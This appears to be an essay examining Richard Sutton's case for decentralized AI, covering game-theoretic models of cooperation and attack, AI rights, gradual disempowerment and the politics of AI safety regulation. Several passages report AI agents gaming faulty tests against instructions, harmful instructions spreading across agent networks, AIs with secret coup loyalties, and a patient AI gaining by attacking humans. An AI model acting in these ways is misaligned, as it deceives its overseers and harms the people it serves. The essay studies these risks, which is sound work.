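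Sutton's exception for self-driving cars is sensible, but its implications depend on the reason for it. If a car shouldn't choose its own goals because it could kill someone, that reason applies even more strongly to a superintelligence. If the car's mind is too limited to give it a claim to freedom, then the AIs with the strongest claim could also do the most harm. People accept something similar with human adults, who are freer and more dangerous than toddlers. But this comparison has the same weakness as Sutton's comparison of AIs to children, because an AI wouldn't automatically get the same upbringing or be subject to the same police.

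It is also unclear what an AI's own goals would be. An RL agent gets its reward from whoever sets up the problem, so someone has to choose it. Declining to control the agent's goals could mean letting many people choose different rewards, or leaving the reward alone once the agent is running.

### When cooperation holds

Sutton's remedy is a claim about incentives, so game theory can help to check it. The standard model of cooperation without an enforcer is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs have conventional letters:

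- If both cooperate, each gets R = 3.
- If both defect, each gets P = 1.
- If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0.

In a single game, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two sensible players therefore end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

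Repetition changes this. Let w be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one, so that at w = 0.9 a point next round is worth 0.9 of a point now. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − w) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

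3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/4 here. At w = 0.9, the cooperator's total is 30 and the defector's is 14.

The repeated game fits Sutton's picture well because nobody is in charge and the players needn't like each other or share a goal. They keep cooperating because defecting could lose them the 3s they would earn in later rounds. Someone who wants more cooperation can get it by changing the payoffs or making future meetings more likely. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, though. Two players who both defect in every round are also stuck, since neither gains by being the first to cooperate.

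If one player can remove the other, the victim can't punish the attacker, so the attacker no longer earns 1 in every later round. Instead, it earns whatever it can alone, X, which replaces P in the formula. If X is 2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If X is 3, the threshold is 1, and a player who discounts the future even slightly will attack.

Suppose also that the attacker loses 10 points once in the fighting, then earns 4 a round because it has the other side's land and power stations as well. Attacking is worth 5 − 10 + 4w/(1 − w). At w = 0.8, peace is worth more, 15 points to 11. At w = 0.95, attacking is worth more, 71 points to 60. So the patient player attacks and the impatient one keeps the peace, which is the reverse of the ordinary game. These numbers are only an illustration, but the reversal should worry anyone who wants to build agents that aim for the largest total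 reward over years.

The stronger player might also stop needing the weaker one. R then falls for the stronger player, because it gains less from cooperating. If its R is 1.5, its threshold is 3.5/4, or about 0.88, and if its R is 1, its threshold is 1. Cooperation can end this way without either side attacking the other. The weaker player can still refuse to cooperate, but its refusal does the stronger player almost no harm.

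### Societies that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the same worry to whole societies, without assuming an AI plot or a sudden takeover. (Duvenaud, whose account of the idea appeared earlier, is a co-author.) They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

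In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Most of the economy is people making things for other people. States' need for taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers pushed them to build schools and extend political rights. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people get richer while their share of influence shrinks, and a severe one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

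Sutton's best evidence is that people with different goals live together peacefully much of the time, but they have always needed one another, and superintelligence might end that need. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, objects that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair, since a long stall in AI would leave people needed for longer. But Sutton can't make much use of it, because he himself expects researchers to continue past human level.

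### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher who care mainly about human safety, make the most developed case for treating AIs as something other than tools. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) models humans and human-level AIs with the payoffs above multiplied by 1,000. Under present law an AI is its maker's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of the company's goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and an AI that expects this has a reason to resist. Each side's best strategy is then to attack, whatever the other does. So Salib and Goldstein agree with Sutton that control can provoke conflict.

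They show that promising AIs a right not to be deleted wouldn't fix this. Such a right moves value from humans to AIs without creating any, so AIs would expect humans to revoke it once honoring it meant giving up too much. It also works only for certain payoffs. When humans exploit AIs that don't fight back, humans get 5,000 and the AIs get 0. Humans must hand over more than 1,000 for the AIs to prefer obeying to fighting, and must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Both are possible with 5,000 to share, but with 3,999 no transfer could get the players out of the prisoner's dilemma.

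Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. An AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing time to use on its own projects. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of billions more such deals makes peace worth far more than victory. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, but mutual attack remains possible because a side that expects an attack should still attack.

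This proposal is close to Sutton's idea of changing the world the AI lives in, and it explains why the change would work, which Sutton mostly does not. But its AIs look more like companies than citizens. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs, and they think that giving AIs rights to privacy, to reproduce and to improve themselves would make people less safe. An AI that could quickly become much stronger would upset the payoffs, and humans who saw this coming would have a reason to attack while they still could. The agents Sutton wants to build are meant to keep improving in this way, by learning continually from experience without needing anyone's permission.

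The scheme also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights will do little good once that stops being true, though they expect it to happen later than many people think. Even an AI that is better at every job may hire people for some of them, because its own time is worth more elsewhere. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, shows only that people could find work at some wage. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether that wage would buy food if AIs were bidding for the same land and energy.

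### How groups of AI agents behave

Agents built on language models now work in teams, so researchers can study cooperation among AIs directly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey, and Gillian Hadfield, who moderated the Toronto session, is one of its many co-authors. It sorts the failures into three kinds. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude, for example by fixing prices. Price-fixing is also decentralized cooperation, which makes Sutton's remark about the source of all good look too generous.

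One of their points, that aligning every AI perfectly with its owner wouldn't prevent conflict, supports Sutton's case. Owners have conflicting interests, and their AIs would inherit them. Safety work that focuses on one AI and one user therefore leaves out much of the problem, as Sutton's argument implies.

The experiments they collect are less encouraging. In GovSim, a 2024 test, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are far weaker than today's, so the figure is mostly of historical interest. In another 2024 experiment, which bears more directly on Sutton's remedy, populations of AI agents played a repeated sharing game, and successful strategies passed to the next generation. Populations of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the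 time throughout. OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Google's Gemini was often below 60%. Since all three played the same game, the difference came from the models, and changing only their environment wouldn't have been enough.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether current agents get high rewards or scores in ways their designers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told the agents not to game the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. They could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

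Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' work that showed whether the automatic check had accepted each entry. Of the agents who saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

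Some of the results support Sutton. Agents' surroundings strongly affected whether they cheated. Among lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated when shown one added sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests counts as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty team record without that sentence. Correction by peers also worked. In groups where one teammate had cheated and nobody had labelled the work, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 after two warnings. In networks of 256 agents, 12% cheated after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

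But peer pressure was weaker than official approval. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted it. Cooperation among these agents was only as good as the check they all relied on. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, which someone has to run.

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the six commercial models, hardly fits this account. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. As in the sharing game, the model's training seems to have mattered as well as its surroundings. The ranking of models may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The evidence is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments,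 used a single OpenAI model for 14 of them, and tested only programming. An agent that cheats on a test is also very different from one that turns against its owners.

### Hidden goals

Sutton worries that AIs could corrupt themselves by sharing what they learn. In conversation with Patel, he imagined an AI that gets more computing power and could use it either to make itself more capable or to send out a copy of itself to learn about something else, such as Indonesia, and report back. If the original could absorb everything its copies learned, it would become very powerful. But Sutton thinks "you can lose your mind this way", because what a copy brings back could contain viruses or hidden goals that change the original or take it over. He expects this kind of corruption to become a big issue and described it as a new form of cybersecurity.

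Researchers have already produced simple versions. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions across a network of up to a million AI agents through their ordinary exchanges. In another, text instructions copied themselves from agent to agent. Vaid's experiments also suggest that how agents pass on knowledge matters. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. An AI might therefore be safer reading its copy's report than absorbing the copy's full memory.

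Sutton rightly warns that an AI could be destroyed by letting in a mind whose goals it can't check, even one that began as a copy of itself. This is much like the concern he usually dismisses, since people who admit powerful AIs as fellow citizens would be letting in minds that never shared their goals. His best reply is that every mind should guard itself, which needs no central authority. That's consistent, but it also means that people are entitled to inspect AIs, and turn some away, before they trust them.

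### Which values would survive

Sutton mostly assumes that cooperation would win out among many AIs. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued for this view at length in a keynote in San Diego in December 2025. He was answering a common fear that competition among trillions of AIs would strip away every value except the drive for resources. Humans also evolved under fierce competition, he argued, and it gave them affection, curiosity and anger at cheats. Competition can produce kindness because a group whose members cooperate usually beats individuals who fight one another.

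Millidge thinks this works only under certain conditions. Agents must have roughly equal power, so that coalitions can restrain the strong. They must deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated, and have something to gain from trade. Their computing power must also be limited, so that they follow general rules such as not stealing instead of calculating each time whether theft would benefit them. Most of these conditions restate those of the repeated game, and Millidge isn't sure AIs will meet them. For instance, AIs might merge, making it hard to say who is cooperating with whom. One part of a merged mind might then start reproducing for its own benefit, much like a cancer.

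In the talk, Sutton notes that an AI could be more powerful than any other agent without being more powerful than all of them together. This helps him with the problem of a player who can remove another. If such an AI attacked people, the other agents might join together to stop it, provided they cared what happened to people.

Several commenters on the transcript doubted that AIs would cooperate with humans. One saw no reason to expect the AIs' coalitions to include humans, and pointed out that companies have reputations and honour agreements, but a world of only companies would be dead. Another argued that someone who acts friendly only because it is useful, rather than valuing friendship for its own sake, will betray an ally as soon as the friendship stops being useful. A third pointed to how humans, who cooperate with other humans of similar power, have treated other animals.

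Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice-president who debated Sutton in Toronto, would object to that last comparison. He liked Sutton's view of technology as an ecology, and said it conflicts with the habit of seeing intelligence as a ladder of dominance, which he called patriarchal and blamed for some of the fear of AI. Weak species can survive in an ecology. Salib and Goldstein mention the small cleaner fish that swim into predators' mouths, eat the debris off their teeth and come out alive. This illustrates what Sutton hopes for, but the fish are safe because the predator wants clean teeth, and a species with nothing to offer can still go extinct, as the dodo did.

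Millidge, too, would intervene rather than leave the outcome to competition. In the talk, Millidge recommends aligning as many AIs as possible with overlapping, though not necessarily identical, values, so that they have a reason to band together against any AI that goes wrong. Millidge also suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part in AI society rather than just watch it. Giving AIs overlapping values differs from leaving their goals alone, but it is close to what Sutton accepted when Patel pressed him about children, that people might pass on general principles.

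## The charge that AI safety advocacy is a pretext for centralizing power

Sutton argues for cooperation, and he thinks that much of what his opponents call AI safety amounts to a demand for a central authority with power over everybody else. Other critics go further and call the warnings a pretext for gaining power or money. If they're right, the public should perhaps worry less about AI and more about the people giving the warnings.

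### What Sutton alleges

At the Upper Bound conference in Edmonton in May 2025, Sutton cited calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as examples of centralized control. The Logic reports that he attributed them all to fear and compared them to efforts to control populations, such as speech restrictions and tariffs. He drew the same parallel in Singapore that June and in Los Angeles in February 2026. In the abstract of the Los Angeles talk, he recommends avoiding "centralized control based on fear/safety".

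The parallel holds only in part. A speech restriction limits people, who have rights, while a safety requirement limits what a company may release, much like requiring a drug company to run trials before it sells a pill. Sutton can reply that a powerful AI would be more like a citizen than a pill, but his opponents don't share that view, and he doesn't apply it to today's systems. He told the Bulgarian news agency BTA at a forum in Heidelberg that most current AI is merely computation and not truly intelligent (*2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton*, 2025). Limits on computing power fit his comparison better, because a government would have to monitor many researchers to enforce them.

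It is less clear whether Sutton is accusing anyone of bad faith. NUS News reported him saying in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". This could mean that the advocates are hiding their aims, or only that their proposals lead to central control whatever their aims. The rest of his answer favours the second reading. He said the calls were rooted in fear, which suggests that the advocates are sincere. His worry was that the authorities who gained the power might abuse it and become authoritarian, or bring "a sort of sclerotic friction" into people's lives.

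He made a similar argument more bluntly in Heidelberg. Asked about a proposal for a United Nations framework on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), he told BTA that he was strongly opposed, that he holds libertarian views and that it is "far too early for regulation about AI". He said that if people want someone in control, it would be some government, and maybe Donald Trump. He would rather live in something like a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete, because he thinks dystopia follows whenever one dominates.

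"Far too early" is hard to reconcile with Sutton's own forecast. In March 2025, BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"* reported that he put the chance of human-like AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Five years isn't long for a parliament to write a law, set up an agency and hire people who understand the subject.

Sutton came closest to alleging a bad motive in a speech in Shanghai in September 2025. According to the Shanghai government, he called fear of AI overblown and blamed "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" for stirring it up. He didn't name them or say whether they gained power, money or attention. He sounds let down rather than suspicious when he talks about fellow researchers. He told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line", but also that he was disappointed in colleagues for "playing into" a story that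 could demonize their field, which people can do sincerely. So his main charge is that honest fear leads to harmful concentrations of power, and he sometimes adds that unnamed others exploit the fear.

*外滩大会:图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿提出AI正进入“经验时代”* (李, 2025), a Chinese account of the Shanghai speech, reports that Sutton also praised institutions such as markets and governments, which help people cooperate and punish those who wreck cooperation. If governments may punish such people, they need some rule about what counts as wrecking cooperation, and a ban on releasing a model that helps people attack power grids looks like such a rule. Sutton would have to explain why a safety requirement can't be part of the institutions he approves of.

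### Baptists, bootleggers and regulatory capture

The economist Bruce Yandle noticed in the 1980s that Baptists and bootleggers both supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers sold more illegal liquor when the shops shut. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and from free, open models. He suspects some apparent Baptists of being bootleggers too, since universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to criticize AI.

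Economists call the bootleggers' prize regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. A rule can favour large companies if following it costs the same whatever a company's size. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 25% for a start-up that brings in $20 million and may give up. The big company can then want the rule even though it dislikes paperwork, because the rule takes a far larger share of its smaller rivals' revenue.

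In October 2023, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on social media of attempting regulatory capture. He told the physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. LeCun feared that a small number of companies would control AI. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away, so rules against open models would have hurt his employer.

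In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This is much stronger than anything in Sutton's speeches, because Sacks attributed a strategy to a specific company and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

The best of these arguments doesn't depend on safety advocates' motives. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a programmer who teaches machine learning, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model won't do harm, just as a manufacturer can't build a computer that nobody could use to email a blackmail threat. Rules that demand such a guarantee would therefore push companies to keep the full model to themselves and sell the public a restricted service. Because the full model is vastly more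 powerful than the service, he argues, the companies would have knowledge and abilities that nobody else had, including the governments meant to supervise them.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto AI company Cohere, made a milder complaint the same year. He wrote that stoking existential fear "has served as a distraction", according to the Ottawa Business Journal. But he addressed people in the industry who "earnestly believe" in doomsday, so he was not accusing them of dishonesty.

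### Motive, effect and danger

The charge often combines three claims: that safety advocates want power, that their policies would concentrate power whatever their motives, and that the danger is therefore unreal. Evidence for the first two doesn't establish the third, just as bootleggers' profits from Sunday closing laws didn't show that alcohol was harmless.

A bad motive is a reason to give someone's testimony less weight. To work out how much less, we can start with a speaker who has nothing to gain. Suppose this speaker would warn people 80% of the time if advanced AI were seriously dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't, and a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that it is. In 100 such cases, the speaker would give 8 warnings in the 10 where the danger is real and 18 in the 90 where it isn't. Since 8 of the 26 warnings are correct, a listener who hears one should raise their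 estimate from 10% to about 31%.

If the speaker turns out to be a chief executive who would profit from regulation and would have issued the warning whether or not AI was dangerous, the warning carries no information, and the listener should return to the original estimate of 10%. Exposing the motive can't push the estimate below 10% unless the speaker was more likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger. Anyone arguing that AI is safe therefore needs a reason that concerns AI, not just the speaker's motive. The numbers here are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them.

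The claim that safety policies would concentrate power doesn't show that AI is safe either. Governments have abused quarantine powers, but plague was still dangerous. Someone could accept everything Howard says and conclude that the world faces two serious dangers, one from powerful AI and one from whoever controls it.

The better critics also argue about the danger itself. Andreessen thinks an AI won't decide to kill people because it is not alive and evolution never gave it a drive to survive. Sutton believes AIs with different goals can cooperate with humans. Whether these arguments are right does not depend on whether safety advocates are honest.

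### Who gained power in 2026

In June 2026 the United States came close to the situation Sutton described in Heidelberg nine months earlier. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. A few days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for all its customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the Commerce Department's order to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that officials thought could give unapproved people access to Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

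OpenAI came under similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Commentators who rarely agree have concluded that the arrangement isn't truly voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Officials reportedly finalized the framework in August and kept it secret. In October the legal publication Lawfare published a list of what the public still didn't know. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it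 and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Sutton can fairly cite some of this as support. Worry about dangerous models gave officials a new power over companies, which they used with little explanation. Safety advocates were involved too, since a commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration and a loss for Sacks's wing.

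But the details fit the theory badly. Officials didn't need a safety law because they had export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes. Their administration had also promised to stay out of the industry's way. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes what followed as case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) treats the order as part of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion. The lack of regulation that Sutton recommends left officials free to improvise. A statute with published thresholds, a testing procedure and a right to go to court would have constrained them more.

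Transformer takes roughly this view. It accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June order "the worst version" of licensing because officials applied it after release, with no agreed test. It also couldn't tell whether officials cared about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. Sutton might reply that a government willing to do that would bend a statute too. That is a fair point, though a statute is harder to bend because a judge can check officials' actions against its text.

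The episode also counts against at least the strong form of Sacks's accusation. If Anthropic was running a sophisticated strategy to capture its regulator, the strategy led to the loss of its two best products for almost three weeks. This doesn't prove that the company's motives were pure, because such a strategy could have gone wrong.

A lawsuit in September gave the bootlegger theory a more promising test. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers were suing the four companies. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The idea makes economic sense, because if every seller agrees to improve its product more slowly, each can spend less on research without losing customers to the others. Outsiders might be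 unable to tell such a cartel from a sincere safety pact.

The evidence for a cartel is thin so far, because public calls to slow AI down do not amount to an agreement to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow waiver of competition law so that companies could discuss safety, which a cartel would not usually do. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for a waiver. Still, the suit exposes a difficulty for safety advocates, who want rivals to coordinate but need a way to keep them from also coordinating on prices.

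In October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

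In Yandle's story, bootleggers usually ask for heavy rules that their rivals can't afford, and Baptists give them moral cover, usually without knowing it. Anthropic was asking for lighter rules, though a cynic can say that it was writing its own rules in private, which is how regulatory capture usually starts. The safety advocates' reaction matters more, because they read the bill and objected instead of giving the company cover. People who treat Anthropic and the safety movement as one lobby have trouble explaining that.

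### Advocates with little to gain

Many people who warn about AI own no company that regulation would protect. Arab News reported that Hinton quit Google in 2023, after a decade there, to speak more freely about the dangers. He joined calls to slow AI down in September 2026. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton thinks the risk of losing control is significant and that experts are guessing at the odds. He would probably not admit this uncertainty if he wanted to spread panic.

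In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, calls for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. According to the same report, workers at major AI companies had recently resigned with warnings. Resigning is an unlikely way to seek influence over an AI company, since it means giving up a job there. Bengio has no obvious commercial reason to want arms control for AI, but such a system would need inspectors and governments with a great deal of power, so it could centralize power even if that isn't his motive.

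Andreessen's wider suspicion that salaries and grants make people bootleggers extends to professors. The Logic's *Doom, Inc* presents fear of AI as a well-funded global movement, and opens with a retired researcher in Mexico receiving an email from Tegmark inviting him to join Hinton, Bengio and Amodei. Money can affect which warnings the public hears. But Canada offers something close to a controlled comparison, because Sutton, Hinton and Bengio hold equivalent positions at its three AI institutes, as The Logic points out. They still reach different conclusions about AI danger, so their jobs can't explain the disagreement.

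Critics of AI safety advocacy have interests too. Andreessen invests in AI, LeCun worked for Meta, and Sutton now has his own laboratory, as Constantin reported. Disqualifying everyone with a stake in the outcome would leave few people to discuss AI. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI for many years. When the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him what motivates the heads of AI companies, he said he tries not to pretend he knows what goes on in people's heads, but that many of them wrote about the danger long before they were billionaires.

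Advocates have a more practical reply to the worry about start-ups, that a rule can exempt small companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, applies its main duties only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up with $20 million would pay nothing under such a rule. The exemption addresses Andreessen's objection better than Howard's, because it keeps small companies in business without giving them, or anyone else, access to the strongest models.

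### Concentrated power as an AI danger

Some of the people who most fear AI also fear the concentration of power that critics accuse them of wanting. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs won't need humans. He said that if at most five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest systems, about ten minds will decide almost everything. *The Narrow Path*, by the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, names "dystopian centralized control" as one of two bad outcomes, along with uncontrollable chaos.

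Some people with ties to the AI companies share the concern. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) criticizes the idea of an AI benevolent dictator and discusses Amodei's tentative suggestion that AI systems might one day distribute resources to humans. The writer, who has links to OpenAI and Harvard, also doubts that a country can reach a decentralized future by centralized means, a view consistent with Sutton's, and compares the attempt to bloody revolutions that end in authoritarian regimes.

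Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They point out that anyone who wanted to seize a country has historically needed help from many people, including soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. AI could do those jobs instead. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and a small group having sole access to the abilities a coup would need, such as hacking and weapons design. A safety programme that put the best AI inside one government project could make all of this easier.

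"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends some measures that Sutton should like, such as giving several independent groups access to strong AI and having armed forces buy from more than one supplier. It also recommends that outsiders check AI systems for hidden loyalties and that developers build systems that refuse to help with a coup. Sutton objects to people fixing an AI's goals, but building a robot soldier that won't fire on parliament means fixing its goals. He could reply that an AI free to choose its own goals might also refuse, but it might instead choose to take power itself.

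## How other reinforcement-learning researchers see the danger

Andrew Barto, Sutton's former supervisor, has signed a public warning about human extinction, and when he and Sutton won the Turing Award he criticized the way companies release AI. The suspicion that people warn about AI to gain power is hard to apply to him, because he is a retired professor with no AI company to protect. Public money helped to pay for his research, according to the US National Science Foundation's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*. In a joint interview with Sutton, reported in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), Barto said he sometimes went without funding because he wouldn't switch to a more fashionable topic.

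### Who signed the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Barto, David Silver and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlphaGo paper with Silver, also signed, as did John Schulman, who devised PPO, an RL algorithm that developers have used to train language models on human ratings.

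Sutton had evidently not signed the extinction statement when the Center for AI Safety published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The press release names both authors of the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, but calls Barto only "an author" of the standard reinforcement-learning textbook, which he wrote with Sutton. The Logic, reporting on Sutton's 2025 speech in Edmonton, wrote that he "doesn't buy the existential argument".

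The signatures of Barto, Silver and Legg show that they take extinction seriously enough to put it beside nuclear war, but not how likely they think it is or what they think governments should do. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, and its organizers kept it short so that people could voice concern about the worst risks without much else to argue over. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 1% could sign in good conscience, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, about as many as died in the Second World War.

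Sutton would probably object most to the global response the organizers wanted. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said in the press release that the risk "will require global action", and he pointed to the cooperation that reduced the risk of nuclear war. Sutton told BTA in 2025 that he was strongly opposed to a United Nations framework for AI. But signing the one-sentence statement didn't commit Barto or Silver to supporting global action. A researcher could consistently accept the danger and share Sutton's dislike of global authorities.

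### Barto's complaint about untested bridges

In March 2025, Barto criticised AI products that people were already using. TechSpot, drawing on a Financial Times interview, reported his view that releasing AI software to millions of people without safeguards is wrong. He and Sutton compared AI companies to engineers who test a bridge by letting people use it.

Taken literally, "without safeguards" was too strong even then, because the largest companies did test their models before release and trained them to refuse some requests. The comparison works better as a complaint about standards. A bridge engineer calculates the load in advance, adds a margin and can explain why the bridge will stand. Nobody could do that for a language model in 2025. One reason is that a chatbot, unlike a bridge, has millions of uses, so its designers can't list everything that might go wrong. A supporter of the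 current approach could say that wide release is therefore the only real test. Barto could answer that this is a reason to release a model to fewer people at first.

TechSpot attributes the bridge comparison to both men, and reports that they also dismissed ChatGPT as a money-making machine that would never lead to artificial general intelligence. This is consistent with Sutton's remark to BetaKit, the same month, that "the doomers are out of line", since a person can think a company careless without thinking that its product could end humanity. The comparison is harder to reconcile with the Edmonton speech two months later, in which Sutton listed safety requirements among his examples of centralized control. Bridges are safe partly because public authorities make engineers follow a building code. If AI companies ought to work as carefully as bridge builders, somebody has to make the careless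 ones do it. Sutton could leave that to customers and the courts, but people don't usually consider those enough to keep bridges safe.

### What Barto and Sutton wrote in 2018

Barto and Sutton once took a joint position on safety. The second edition of their *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) ends with several pages on the future of AI, starting with the warnings that AI might threaten society or even humanity. They recalled a 2000 talk in which Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, used the Greek myths of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for people's benefit, and Pandora, who opened a box and let out every kind of trouble. Simon thought that new knowledge always brings both benefits and trouble, but that people design their future rather than just watch it, so their decisions can affect the balance. Barto and Sutton agreed and applied this view to reinforcement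 learning.

Their main technical worry was that RL agents find unexpected ways to get reward. They wrote that anyone who has worked with RL has probably seen this. Sometimes the agent solves the problem in a clever new way, which is welcome, but sometimes it breaks a rule the designer never thought to write down.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets one point for each gram of dust it picks up, and 40 grams settle on the floor each day. Normal cleaning earns 40 points a day. But if the robot also tips its bag out on the floor and sweeps up the same dust ten times, it earns another 400 points. Its value function will come to rate a dirty floor highly because picking up dust earns points. The learning is working correctly, but the designer rewarded collecting dust when the goal was a clean room.

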